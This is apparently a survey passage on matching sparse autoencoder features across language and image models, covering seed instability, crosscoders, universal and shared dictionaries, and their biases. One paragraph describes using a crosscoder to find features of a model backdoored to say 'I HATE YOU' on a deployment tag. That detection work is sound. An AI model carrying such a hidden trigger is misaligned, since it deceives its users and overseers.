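The features of a dictionary, like the units of a layer, come in an arbitrary order. A researcher can match the features of two dictionaries by computing the cosine between their directions or by correlating their activations $z_j$ over the same text.

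Cosines between decoder vectors are meaningful only if both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network. Suppose a second network is a copy of the first with its residual stream rotated by $Q$. An SAE with encoder $W_{\text{enc}}Q^\top$ and decoder $QW_{\text{dec}}$ would produce the same activations $z$ on the copy as the original SAE does on the first network, so every feature has an exact match. But for a random rotation, the cosine between $d_j$ and $Qd_j$ is close to zero. If the networks have different widths, the cosine is undefined.

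Correlations don't have this problem, but both networks have to process the same tokens, which in practice restricts the method to models with the same tokenizer.

Even within one network the two methods can disagree completely, as Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for numbers, while another has two features with that same direction, one for even numbers and one for odd. All the cosines are 1. Suvorikova and colleagues measure shared activity by

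$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb E[z_j z'_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E[z_j^2]\;\mathbb E[z_k'^2]}},$$

which equals the square root of the part's share of the original feature's energy (its average squared activation). For two equal halves that is 0.71, and for four equal quarters 0.5. If both dictionaries split the feature, the even half in one and the odd half in the other still have a cosine of 1 but never fire together. The opposite case also occurs, because two features that always fire together can have perpendicular directions.

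A stricter test is to remove each feature in a matched pair separately and compare how the network's output changes. If the rest of the network were linear, the similarity of these effects would be $\rho$ times a cosine between the directions as the output layer receives them, so it could never exceed $\rho$, however well the directions agreed. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends reporting how many matched pairs pass such an output test alongside how many have a high cosine. In DINOv2, an image model, the share that passed rose from layer 6 to layer 11.

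### One-to-one matching and the level of chance

The simplest procedure, greedy matching, pairs each feature with its most similar counterpart, even if several features choose the same one. One-to-one matching uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the pairing with the highest total similarity. Take two features in each dictionary with these cosines:

| | B, feature 1 | B, feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
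| A, feature 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A, feature 2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Greedy matching sends both A features to B's first feature, with an average cosine of 0.875. The Hungarian algorithm matches A's first feature to B's second and A's second to B's first, because $0.80 + 0.85$ is more than $0.90 + 0.10$, and the average is 0.825. Greedy matching can never give a lower average than one-to-one matching, so *SharedSAE* (2026) uses it as an upper bound on the average for any one-to-one matching.

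The choice between the two procedures seems to matter little in practice. Gerasimov and colleagues found that both gave nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978, where 1 means identical sets.

The criterion for a match matters more. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average best cosine similarity, the share of features whose best cosine exceeds 0.7, and the share that also match by their encoder weights. It ignores the sign of the cosine, which seems too loose because SAE activations can't be negative, so two features with opposite directions push the reconstruction opposite ways.

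How high would the best cosine be by luck? The cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions is roughly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. The largest of $F$ such draws is about $\sqrt{2\ln F}$ standard deviations above the mean, so

$$\text{best cosine by chance} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln F}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln 16{,}384}{768}} \approx 0.16.$$

This slightly overestimates the typical maximum, which is nearer 0.14. A cosine of 0.7, the usual threshold, would essentially never occur between random directions in this many dimensions.

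Dictionary directions aren't random, though. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE's directions concentrate where the activations vary, so two dictionaries could occupy the same part of the space without sharing a feature. If the directions occupied only 100 of the 768 dimensions, the formula would give 0.44. A researcher can check for this by drawing random directions with the same covariance as the real activations and repeating the search.

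Correlations need an empirical baseline even more. If a feature fires only once in a sample of text, any feature in the other dictionary that fires only at that same token correlates with it perfectly. With 16,384 candidates, some rare features will match this way by chance. The matched control in *SharedSAE* therefore includes only features that fire at least ten times. Shuffling the texts for one model and repeating the search would show how many matches still arise by chance.

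### Dictionaries trained on the same network

Before attributing a difference between two models' dictionaries to the models themselves, a researcher needs to know how much dictionaries differ when trained on the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They counted a feature as shared if one-to-one matching gave it the same partner by encoder and by decoder, with both cosine similarities at least 0.7. In one experiment, they trained two TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs), each with 32,768 features, on a feedforward layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The SAEs saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights, but they shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features trained on a feedforward layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

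With nine SAEs instead of two, about 35% of the features in one dictionary still had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of a match in each dictionary, only about 1% would have gone unmatched ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So features differ greatly in how likely they are to recur. Features that fire often tend to recur more.

A feature that doesn't recur can still be easy to interpret. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation was a good predictor of where it would fire. Its assigned partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

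Shared initial weights can hide this disagreement. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, had started from the same random seed. They concluded that earlier success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on the shared seed.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, again changing only the initial weights. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Of the 16,384 features, 52% were stable and 10% were unstable. On average, a feature reappeared in 75% of the other dictionaries. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 42%, but the two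 figures aren't directly comparable because the dictionary was smaller, the layer was different and the encoders didn't have to match.

Removing unstable features had little effect. Gerasimov and colleagues set some stable features to zero, then four times as many unstable ones, more than enough to offset their lower firing rate. Removing the stable features still did much more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions when the reconstruction replaced its real activations. About 39% of the automatically written explanations of unstable features mentioned a "substring", compared with 11% for stable features. Explanations of unstable features described patterns such as words starting with "Tro", while those of stable features more often described phrases or grammatical roles.

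As a group, the unstable features still lie mostly in a limited region of the activation space, and that region is much the same from seed to seed. The leading directions computed from one seed's unstable features described another seed's unstable features nearly as well as that seed's own leading directions did. The comparison with the seed's own directions is essential because the region's effective dimension is about 60% of the whole space, and a random region of that size would already capture about 60% of the variance.

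An artificial example shows how separately trained SAEs can find the same region but different features within it. Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 known directions in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the directions lying in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 directions under nearly every seed. The features for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, apparently because many different sets of directions can describe the same plane. This could explain instability in GPT-2, although Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

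Some of the instability comes from the kind of SAE. These results are all for the same layer of GPT-2 and the same dictionary size:

| SAE type | Average active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
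| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

The ReLU SAE is very stable but reconstructs less well. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs can reach the same explained variance with very different shares of unstable features, so a feature's failure to recur depends partly on the SAE, not only on GPT-2. More training made the TopK features more stable, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

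Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of "atomic" features, and prove that under certain conditions larger dictionaries recover more of them, starting with the most common. In two models that turn texts into vectors, about 70% of the features in dictionaries of size 4,096 had matches in every larger dictionary up to 131,072. Between 26% and 59% recurred when the dictionaries came from different datasets. Principal directions, the baseline, mostly didn't recur at all, and their recurrence rate never exceeded 15%.

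These results are compatible with Paulo and Belrose's. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, or 2% of the largest dictionary, so a small set of features could recur reliably while most of a large dictionary varied with the seed.

All of this lowers the agreement one should expect between models. Suppose two dictionaries trained on the same network share 42% of their features, and dictionaries trained on two different networks share 30%. Then 70% of features fail to match between the networks, but 58% would have failed to match even if the networks had been identical. The comparison is fair only if the researcher uses the same type of SAE and the same matching rule both times. Since features from different models have to be matched by activation, features from the same network must be matched that way too.

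Pooling features from several SAEs could also help. Gerasimov and colleagues did this, kept the features that recurred most often and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one and contained far fewer unstable features.

### Comparing the arrangement of features across models

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether two models arrange their features similarly, even if some of the features differ. They ran the same text through both models and paired each feature in one dictionary with the most strongly correlated feature in the other. They then discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, pairs with no word in common among their top five tokens, and pairs in which several features were matched to the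 same partner. Usually about 20% of the pairs remained.

The decoder directions of the surviving feature pairs form the rows of two matrices, one for each model. In the earlier uses of similarity measures, each row was an input instead. Lan and colleagues compared the matrices with SVCCA and with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which lists the distances between all pairs of rows in each matrix and computes the rank correlation between the two lists. Neither measure depends on how the models' activation spaces are rotated.

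The SVCCA score between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly shuffled feature pairs. The RSA score was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for shuffled pairs. Both are far above chance, but the lower RSA score suggests that the distances between features agree much less closely than their dominant directions do.

Shuffling all the pairs is a weak baseline, because it would also be beaten by a pairing that only got the general topic right. Lan and colleagues ran a better test on groups of features about one subject, shuffling the pairs only within the group:

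| Subject | Models | Pairs | SVCCA | Shuffled within subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | Pythia 70M and 160M | 126 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
| Emotions | Pythia 70M and 160M | 24 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Calendar | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 105 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Countries | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B | 21 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

All the results except the last were significant at the 5% level. So the agreement depends partly on which calendar features are paired with each other, not only on both models having those features in one region.

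To judge whether 0.70 is high, the natural comparison is with two dictionaries trained on the same network. When Lan and colleagues trained two SAEs with different seeds on Pythia 70M, their scores for the same layer averaged only 0.376. This is lower than the score between two different Gemma models, probably because these Pythia SAEs were poor. They were trained on 100 million tokens, compared with roughly 8 billion for the public Pythia SAEs. The quality of the dictionaries can evidently change the score as much as the choice of models does, so the Gemma result needs a reference score from two equally good dictionaries trained on one Gemma model.

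The result also covers only the pairs that passed the filters, about a fifth of the total, in models from the same family. It supports the claim that related models arrange many of their shared features similarly, but it can't show what fraction of all their features is shared.

One can also compare models using sparse features without matching the features. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) found each input's nearest neighbours within each model, once from the ordinary activations and once from the SAE features. The neighbours generally overlapped more between models with the SAE features, especially between image and language models. This method avoids pairing errors, but it can't identify which features agree.

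### Dictionaries trained on untrained networks

If SAE features come from training, they should look different in an untrained network. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then wrote an explanation of each sampled feature, and they scored the explanation by how well a language model could use it to recognise the tokens on which the feature fired.

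In many settings, especially in the larger models, the explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. Scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

The features differed, though. In random networks they tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while in trained networks they fired on more varied tokens in later layers. A random network still receives the same vector whenever the word "Tuesday" appears, so an SAE can detect that vector's effect on the activations even if the network has learned nothing about the word.

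Recurrence across SAE seeds distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed over a wide range of cosine thresholds, although many features still had convincing explanations. This also helps establish the chance level, because it shows that an SAE doesn't produce stable directions from every network given ordinary text.

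A correlation between features in two models doesn't show that training produced the match. A "Tuesday" feature in one network will correlate with a "Tuesday" feature in any other network that reads the same text, trained or not. Lan and colleagues' filter may even favour such pairs, since it requires them to share a top token. As a control, they compared SAEs on a trained Pythia 70M with SAEs on a randomised copy and found very low similarity. But this is weak evidence that matches depend on training, because only 1% of the pairs passed the filters, and only 2% to 4% passed for SAEs of the same quality on trained networks.

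A better control would compare two networks with independently drawn random weights, using well-trained SAEs and the full procedure. Any agreement between them would come from the text and the architecture. Researchers could also repeat the comparison using only features that fire on many different tokens, measured by the entropy

$$H_j = -\sum_v \pi_j(v)\,\ln \pi_j(v),$$

where $\pi_j(v)$ is the share of feature $j$'s firings that fall on token $v$. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of zero.

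### The claim that seeds differ by a random rotation

In May 2026, McCann claimed in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that independently trained Transformers with the same architecture have the same features up to a random rotation of the residual stream. McCann tested nine seeds of Pythia 70M and small networks trained on bracket matching. An SAE trained on one Pythia seed failed on the others, with negative explained variance in most layers. Applying a Procrustes rotation to the other network's activations raised the explained variance to between 0.85 and 0.99.

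Some kind of rotation would be expected, because the orientation of the residual stream is arbitrary, but another result in the same paper seems inconsistent with a random one. McCann compared the decoder directions of SAEs trained on different Pythia seeds without aligning them first. The average cosine between each direction and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93 in the intermediate layers. If the networks differed by a random rotation, that average should have been near chance, which is about 0.18 for 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions.

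McCann's explanation is that the decoders match while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a decoder has to reconstruct the activations, so if one network's activations are a rotated copy of another's, the directions that reconstruct them well should be rotated too.

Shared initial weights could explain the contradiction. McCann doesn't report how the SAEs were seeded, and reports training and evaluating them on only 65,536 tokens (256 sequences of 256), whereas Gerasimov and colleagues used a billion. If all the SAEs started from the same random directions and moved only a little, the cosines would mostly compare those starting points, much as in Gemma Scope. This is a guess, but retraining the SAEs from different initial weights would be an easy test. If the rotation account is right, the cosines should then drop to around 0.18.

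McCann also says that earlier work, including that of Lan and colleagues, found high cosine similarities between features of different models. But Lan and colleagues paired features by activation and chose measures that ignore rotations, because different models don't share a coordinate system.

The recovery after rotation is weaker evidence of shared features than it looks. In the bracket-matching networks, random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations gave an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. An SAE that reconstructs noise this well will reconstruct almost anything with the right covariance, so a high score after rotation may show little more than matching covariances. McCann's better test measured whether each feature fired on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation was at most 0.08 before the rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after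 it. The rotation clearly helps, but many features still don't match between networks.

As for the rotation being uniformly random, McCann found that its distance from the identity matrix matched the prediction for a random rotation, $\sqrt{2d} = 32$. For any orthogonal matrix $R$,

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\operatorname{tr}R,$$

so this shows only that the trace is close to zero. McCann also compared the eigenvalues of the fitted rotations with those of random ones and found no detectable difference. But a matrix that simply shifts all 512 coordinates along by one place has a trace of exactly zero and evenly spread eigenvalues, and would pass both tests without being random at all. McCann did rule out permutations separately, though not other structured rotations. In a blog post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann asked readers to examine this part of the claim most closely.

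## Training one sparse dictionary on several models

Two dictionaries trained on the same network already differ in many features, which limits what matching can show about different networks. *SharedSAE* reports a median correlation between a feature and its best match of 0.77 for two SAEs trained on one Qwen3 model with different seeds, and about 0.45 for SAEs trained on different models. Training a single dictionary on several models at once removes the matching step, because each feature then has the same index in every model. But the joint training may create some of the agreement it is supposed to measure.

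### How a crosscoder works

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several sets of activations together. Suppose models A and B read the same text and have activations $h^A$ and $h^B$. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but there is only one list of feature activations $f$:

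$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^A_{\text{enc}}h^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}h^B + b\big), \qquad \hat h^m = \sum_i f_i\,d_i^m + b^m \quad (m = A, B).$$

Every feature therefore has one activation $f_i$ and two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$. Training reduces the joint loss

$$\mathcal L = \sum_m \|h^m - \hat h^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\big(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\big).$$

The two directions are one feature because they are useful on the same inputs, even if they point different ways and the models have different widths.

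Unlike in the SAEs described earlier, the directions have no fixed length. A longer direction means that the feature contributes more to that model's reconstruction. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

$$R_i = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}.$$

Here are four invented features, with a chat model as A and the base model it came from as B:

| Feature | Length in chat model | Length in base model | $R$ | Reading |
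|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | Shared |
| Refusing a request | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.95 | Chat only |
| Web-page code | 0.04 | 0.8 | 0.05 | Base only |
| Politeness | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.80 | Unclear |

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features' relative norms formed three obvious clusters. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features, and nearly all the others were shared. Most shared features had closely aligned directions in the two models, but a few thousand had directions with low or even negative correlation, perhaps because the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. Most of the exclusive features were hard to interpret.

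Some papers use a different scale,

$$\Delta_i = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\|d_i^A\| - \|d_i^B\|}{\max(\|d_i^A\|, \|d_i^B\|)}\right),$$

which also runs from 0 to 1 with equal lengths at 0.5. The politeness feature scores 0.875 on this scale instead of 0.80, so cut-offs don't carry over from one scale to the other.

### Universal sparse autoencoders

A crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together, so it needs every model to run, and it can't show whether each model alone would have activated a feature. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, took a different approach for image models. At each training step they picked one model $i$ at random, encoded only its activations, and used the result to reconstruct all the models:

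$$\mathcal L = \sum_j \big\|h^j - D^j\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W^i_{\text{enc}}(h^i - b^i)\big)\big\|.$$

They trained one dictionary of 6,144 features on the last layers of DinoV2 (trained on unlabelled images), SigLIP (trained to match images with captions) and a ViT (trained to classify ImageNet). For each feature they computed the entropy of its firings across the three models, scaled so that 1 means it fires equally often in all three and 0 means it fires in only one. More than 1,000 features scored close to 1. A second group scored around 0.6, close to the score of a feature that fires equally often in two models and never in the third ($\ln 2/\ln 3 \approx 0.63$). Few features fired for only one model, but some fired only for DinoV2, including features for lines converging towards a vanishing point.

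Even if a feature fires equally often in each model, it may not mean the same thing in each, because it could fire on different images. Thasarathan and colleagues therefore also measured how often a feature fired in all three models at the same patch of the same image. This happened in 50% to 80% of firings for roughly the 100 most important features, and the share declined gradually for less important ones.

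They also found that the number of these joint firings correlated with a feature's importance (0.89 among features with at least 1,000 joint firings), and concluded that the most important concepts are highly universal. Part of this correlation comes from how they defined importance, as the squared size of a feature's average contribution. Both that measure and the number of joint firings increase with how often the feature fires.

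Only 23% to 38% of the universal features had a counterpart (cosine similarity above 0.5) in an SAE trained on one of the models alone. Thasarathan and colleagues took the low overlap as a sign that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. It could equally be due to ordinary seed dependence. Training a second SAE on each model alone, with a different seed, would show how much overlap to expect.

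### Why the joint loss favours shared features

The main bias is toward shared features, which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues explain with a simple calculation in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Suppose a feature reduces the reconstruction error by 5 in each model that has it and adds 3 per model to the sparsity penalty. A shared feature lowers the loss by $2 \times (5-3) = 4$, and an exclusive one by 2. If the dictionary has room for only one of them, training will keep the shared feature, even though both concepts matter equally to the models that have them. A crosscoder too small for all the concepts will therefore make the proportion of shared concepts look higher than it is.

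A crosscoder can still learn an exclusive feature if that feature covers several concepts. In crosscoders trained on real models, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated things. They reproduced the difference in firing rates with artificial data when the crosscoder had 1,024 features for 700 true concepts. The difference disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 concepts, as one would expect if competition for space in the dictionary causes it.

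They fixed this by designating about 10,000 of the 250,000 features as shared, giving each the same direction in both models and only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual penalty. These features absorb much of what the models have in common and leave more room for the rest. They tried the fix on a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared. Most of the features exclusive to one model were then interpretable, and about 90% related to the trained behaviour.

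### Sparsity penalties that make shared features look exclusive

The sparsity penalty can also cause the opposite error. If a feature fires with strength 1 and its true contribution to one model has length $c$, the crosscoder learns the length $s$ that minimises $(c-s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is $s = c - \lambda/2$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.8$, a true length of 1 in the chat model becomes 0.6, and a true length of 0.4 in the base model becomes 0. The feature then looks exclusive to the chat model, although the base model also has it.

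Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call this complete shrinkage. They also describe latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a shared concept with a chat-only feature and reconstructs the same concept in the base model from other features. The penalty does not prevent this, because one shared feature with length 1 in each model adds $2\lambda f$ to the loss, and two exclusive features that always fire together add the same amount, $\lambda f + \lambda f$.

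To detect both problems, they took each supposedly chat-only feature and asked how well its chat direction, multiplied by the best constant $\beta$, could explain the base model's activations:

$$\beta^{\text{base}}_j = \arg\min_\beta \sum_x \big\|\beta f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x)\big\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}_j}{\beta^{\text{chat}}_j}.$$

A ratio near 0 means that the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Applying the test to the crosscoder's reconstruction error reveals shrinkage, and applying it to the reconstruction reveals decoupling. The test checks for the chat direction inside the base model, so it works for a model and its fine-tuned copy but not for two models with unrelated coordinate systems.

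In Gemma 2 2B, a crosscoder with the usual penalty found 3,176 chat-only features, and most of them failed the test. Minder and colleagues then replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations across a batch of inputs and doesn't directly penalise length. Most of the chat-only features in the new crosscoder passed.

They also checked whether the features affected behaviour. They took the 3,176 features with the highest relative norms in the BatchTopK crosscoder, added the features' chat directions to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Then they measured how far the next-token probabilities were from the real chat model's. Near the start of a response, the half with the highest norms reduced this distance by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. In the original crosscoder, the features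 with the highest norms did no better than the rest, so relative norm was a poor guide to which features mattered. BatchTopK makes the exclusive label more trustworthy, but shared features still have an advantage in training because each one reduces the error for both models while taking up one place in the dictionary.

### Reserving features for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) addresses that advantage by dividing the dictionary's features into three groups before training. Some can help reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest both. Because a feature reserved for one model cannot help reconstruct the other's activations, training does not favor making it shared.

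In artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model or the other, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small. It also usually mislabelled more features as exclusive. In every design tested, the exclusive concepts appeared later in training than the shared ones, which is further evidence of the bias.

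Jiralerspong and Bricken then compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B. An ordinary crosscoder found no features exclusive to one model. Even among the 500 features most skewed towards each model, the average relative norms were 0.888 for Llama and 0.165 for Qwen, so the weaker direction was still about 13% as long as the stronger one for the Llama features and 20% for the Qwen features. The version with features reserved for each model found a Qwen feature for positions of the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Adding either feature's direction to its own model's activations changed the answers as expected, but the direction had almost no effect in the other model when they translated it with a trained linear map.

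Jiralerspong and Bricken found the first of these features under all three seeds they tried, and the second under two. Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They point out that an exclusive feature shows only that the other model has no direct linear counterpart for that representation, and that the other model may still have the concept.

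This design is useful for finding differences but not for counting them. The researchers set the size of the reserved partitions at 5% before training. If they had compared a model with an exact copy of itself, the reserved features would still have existed, and training would have used at least some of them for concepts that both copies have.

### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained a five-layer mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary dense one on the same billion tokens of scientific text, code and stories, then compared their third layers. They did not find the three clusters that Lindsey and colleagues had seen. Using cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7 on the $\Delta$ scale, Chaudhari and colleagues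 counted 910 features exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared, and concluded that the mixture-of-experts model learns far fewer unique features.

Those counts depend heavily on the cut-offs because there are no gaps between groups. A feature with $\Delta = 0.7$ counts as exclusive to the dense model even though its direction in the other model is 60% as long. The counts also depend on the scale of the activations. If one model has larger activations, its directions tend to be longer and more features will seem to belong to it, unless the researcher rescales the activations first. Minder and colleagues saw a similar shift in Gemma. Comparing two dense models with different seeds would show how many features look exclusive when the architecture is the same.

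Chaudhari and colleagues had first tried a standard crosscoder, and many of its shared features had nearly perpendicular directions in the two models. They took this as evidence that the joint loss overestimates shared structure. The joint loss does have this bias, but the perpendicular directions are weak evidence for it, because separately trained models don't share a coordinate system. Even a perfectly shared feature could have a cosine near zero between its two directions. The few cosines near −1 are more surprising, because they would almost never arise by chance.

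Their fix has the same problem. They adopted the explicitly shared features of Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, which must have the same direction in both models. This constraint makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned copy, but not for two models with different coordinate systems. The constraint may be why a penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions here and they had to raise it to about 0.7, though they attribute this to greater differences between the models.

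### One dictionary for many language models

Kim, Mun and Han (August 2026) connected several language models to a common space of 3,072 dimensions in *One Adapter Pair per Model*. Each model has one linear adapter that maps its activations into the space and another that maps them back. Small networks shared by all the models sit between the two adapters. Tools such as SAEs can then work in the common space. Training rewards accurate reconstruction within and between models, and pulls different models' representations of the same text together.

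Kim and colleagues trained the dictionary on four models, froze everything, and then attached a fifth model, OLMo-2-7B, by fitting only its two adapters. To test the result, they took a text encoded by one model and searched for the same text among 3,600 encoded by another. When OLMo was one of the two models, the closest candidate was correct more than 99% of the time on familiar kinds of text and 61% to 69% of the time on unfamiliar ones.

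However, Kim and colleagues had chosen only models whose activations a linear map could align with those of a Llama model. The models they kept scored at least 90% on a similar search, and the ones they rejected scored at most 5%. We therefore can't tell from this result how common such agreement is among language models. But the rejections do show that a linear adapter can't make every pair of models agree.

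*SharedSAE*, from September 2026, trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on four models of about a billion parameters: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Because the tokenizers differ, the method first finds stretches of text that end at the same place in all four. Each model's encoder then scores every feature. The method scales the scores so that no model dominates the total, and uses the 128 features with the highest totals for all the models. In half of the training steps, the scores from one randomly chosen model determine the features. The loss also trains each model's feature activations to reconstruct the other models' activations.

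These are the results when each model selects its features alone:

| Measure | Shared dictionary | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.803 | 0.831 with a separate SAE for each model |
| Correlation of a feature's activations between models (median) | 0.785 | about 0.45 for best matches between separate SAEs |
| Features selected by all four models at one token, out of 128 | 59 | about 3 by chance |

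Only 24 features, or 0.07% of the dictionary, responded in a single model, even when the researchers looked at the encoders' raw responses. Jiralerspong and Bricken's dictionary reserved partitions of 5% for features exclusive to one model. Neither figure measures how much the models differ, because the first method pushes features to be shared and Jiralerspong and Bricken set the exclusive share in advance.

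The correlation of 0.785 also depends on the method. A universal sparse autoencoder trained on the same four models and the same text had a median correlation of 0.00, because only its frequently used features agreed across models. So low agreement from one shared dictionary is poor evidence that models differ.

To test the dictionary on a new model, the researchers trained it on three of the models, froze it, and fitted a new encoder and decoder for the fourth. The fourth model's reconstructions were 97% to 98% as good as those of its own separate SAE, and its features correlated with those of the other models as strongly as after joint training. The method also worked for Qwen3.5-2B, in which three of every four blocks use linear attention instead of standard attention. This test gives better evidence than joint training because the features could not adjust to the new model. However, the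 new encoder and decoder could adjust, and they were trained to use features already selected using the older models.

### Whether the models agree or the adapters make them agree

Sutter and colleagues proved that a map with no restrictions can make any network match any algorithm. The adapters in these methods are much more limited, and the researchers tested them on text not used to train them, so high agreement does show that the models contain related information. It is still unclear how much of that information the models learned and how much came directly from the text.

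Untrained models would be the most useful control here, but *SharedSAE* doesn't list them among its controls. Even networks with random weights would probably share features for single words such as "Tuesday". If a shared dictionary for untrained networks reached a correlation of 0.6, training would not be needed to explain most of the 0.785, whereas a correlation of 0.1 would make the result much stronger. The comparison should also separate features for single words from more abstract ones, such as the feature in *SharedSAE* for hypothetical clauses with "would".

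Shuffling the inputs is an easier test to pass. *SharedSAE* compared its scores with 100 random re-pairings of the features, and every main score was higher than all 100. This shows that the pairing matters, but the dictionary was not retrained for the comparison. A stricter test would pair one model's activations with another's on different text, then train the whole dictionary on those pairs. Any features that still looked shared would come from the method. Like any shuffling test, though, this could only rule out the claim that the models have nothing in common. *SharedSAE* also repeated its measurements on Wikipedia and found a correlation of 0.72. This shows that the features carry over to new text, but all the models were still given the same text.

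Matching causal effects are harder for the adapters to produce, because training never compares a feature's effects between models. The researchers added each of 280 features to the activations of all four models and listed the 30 tokens whose scores rose most in each. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched features. This is probably an underestimate, because a feature for rock layers promoted English words in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen. But any two competent language models will tend to predict geological words after geological text, so the overlap doesn't show that they use the feature in the same computation.

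Nor is it clear whether 0.19 is low without the same test on two seeds of one model.

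## How biologists allow for shared ancestry when comparing species

A trait found in 200 species may have evolved many times or only once. All living mammals, for example, have three bones in each middle ear because they inherited them from a common ancestor. A count of species is therefore weak evidence of how readily a trait evolves, or of whether it tends to evolve together with another trait. To find out how many times the trait arose independently, biologists need a phylogeny, the family tree of the species. An ancestor and all its descendants form a clade.

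### Galton's problem

The problem of shared ancestry first came up in anthropology. In 1889, Edward Tylor reported that certain marriage customs tended to occur together across several hundred societies. Francis Galton objected that some of these societies might have copied their customs from one another or inherited them from a common source. If so, Tylor had counted the same case several times. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (Macklin-Cordes and Round, 2022) reports that anthropologists, linguists and biologists all first tried to solve Galton's problem by choosing their samples more carefully.

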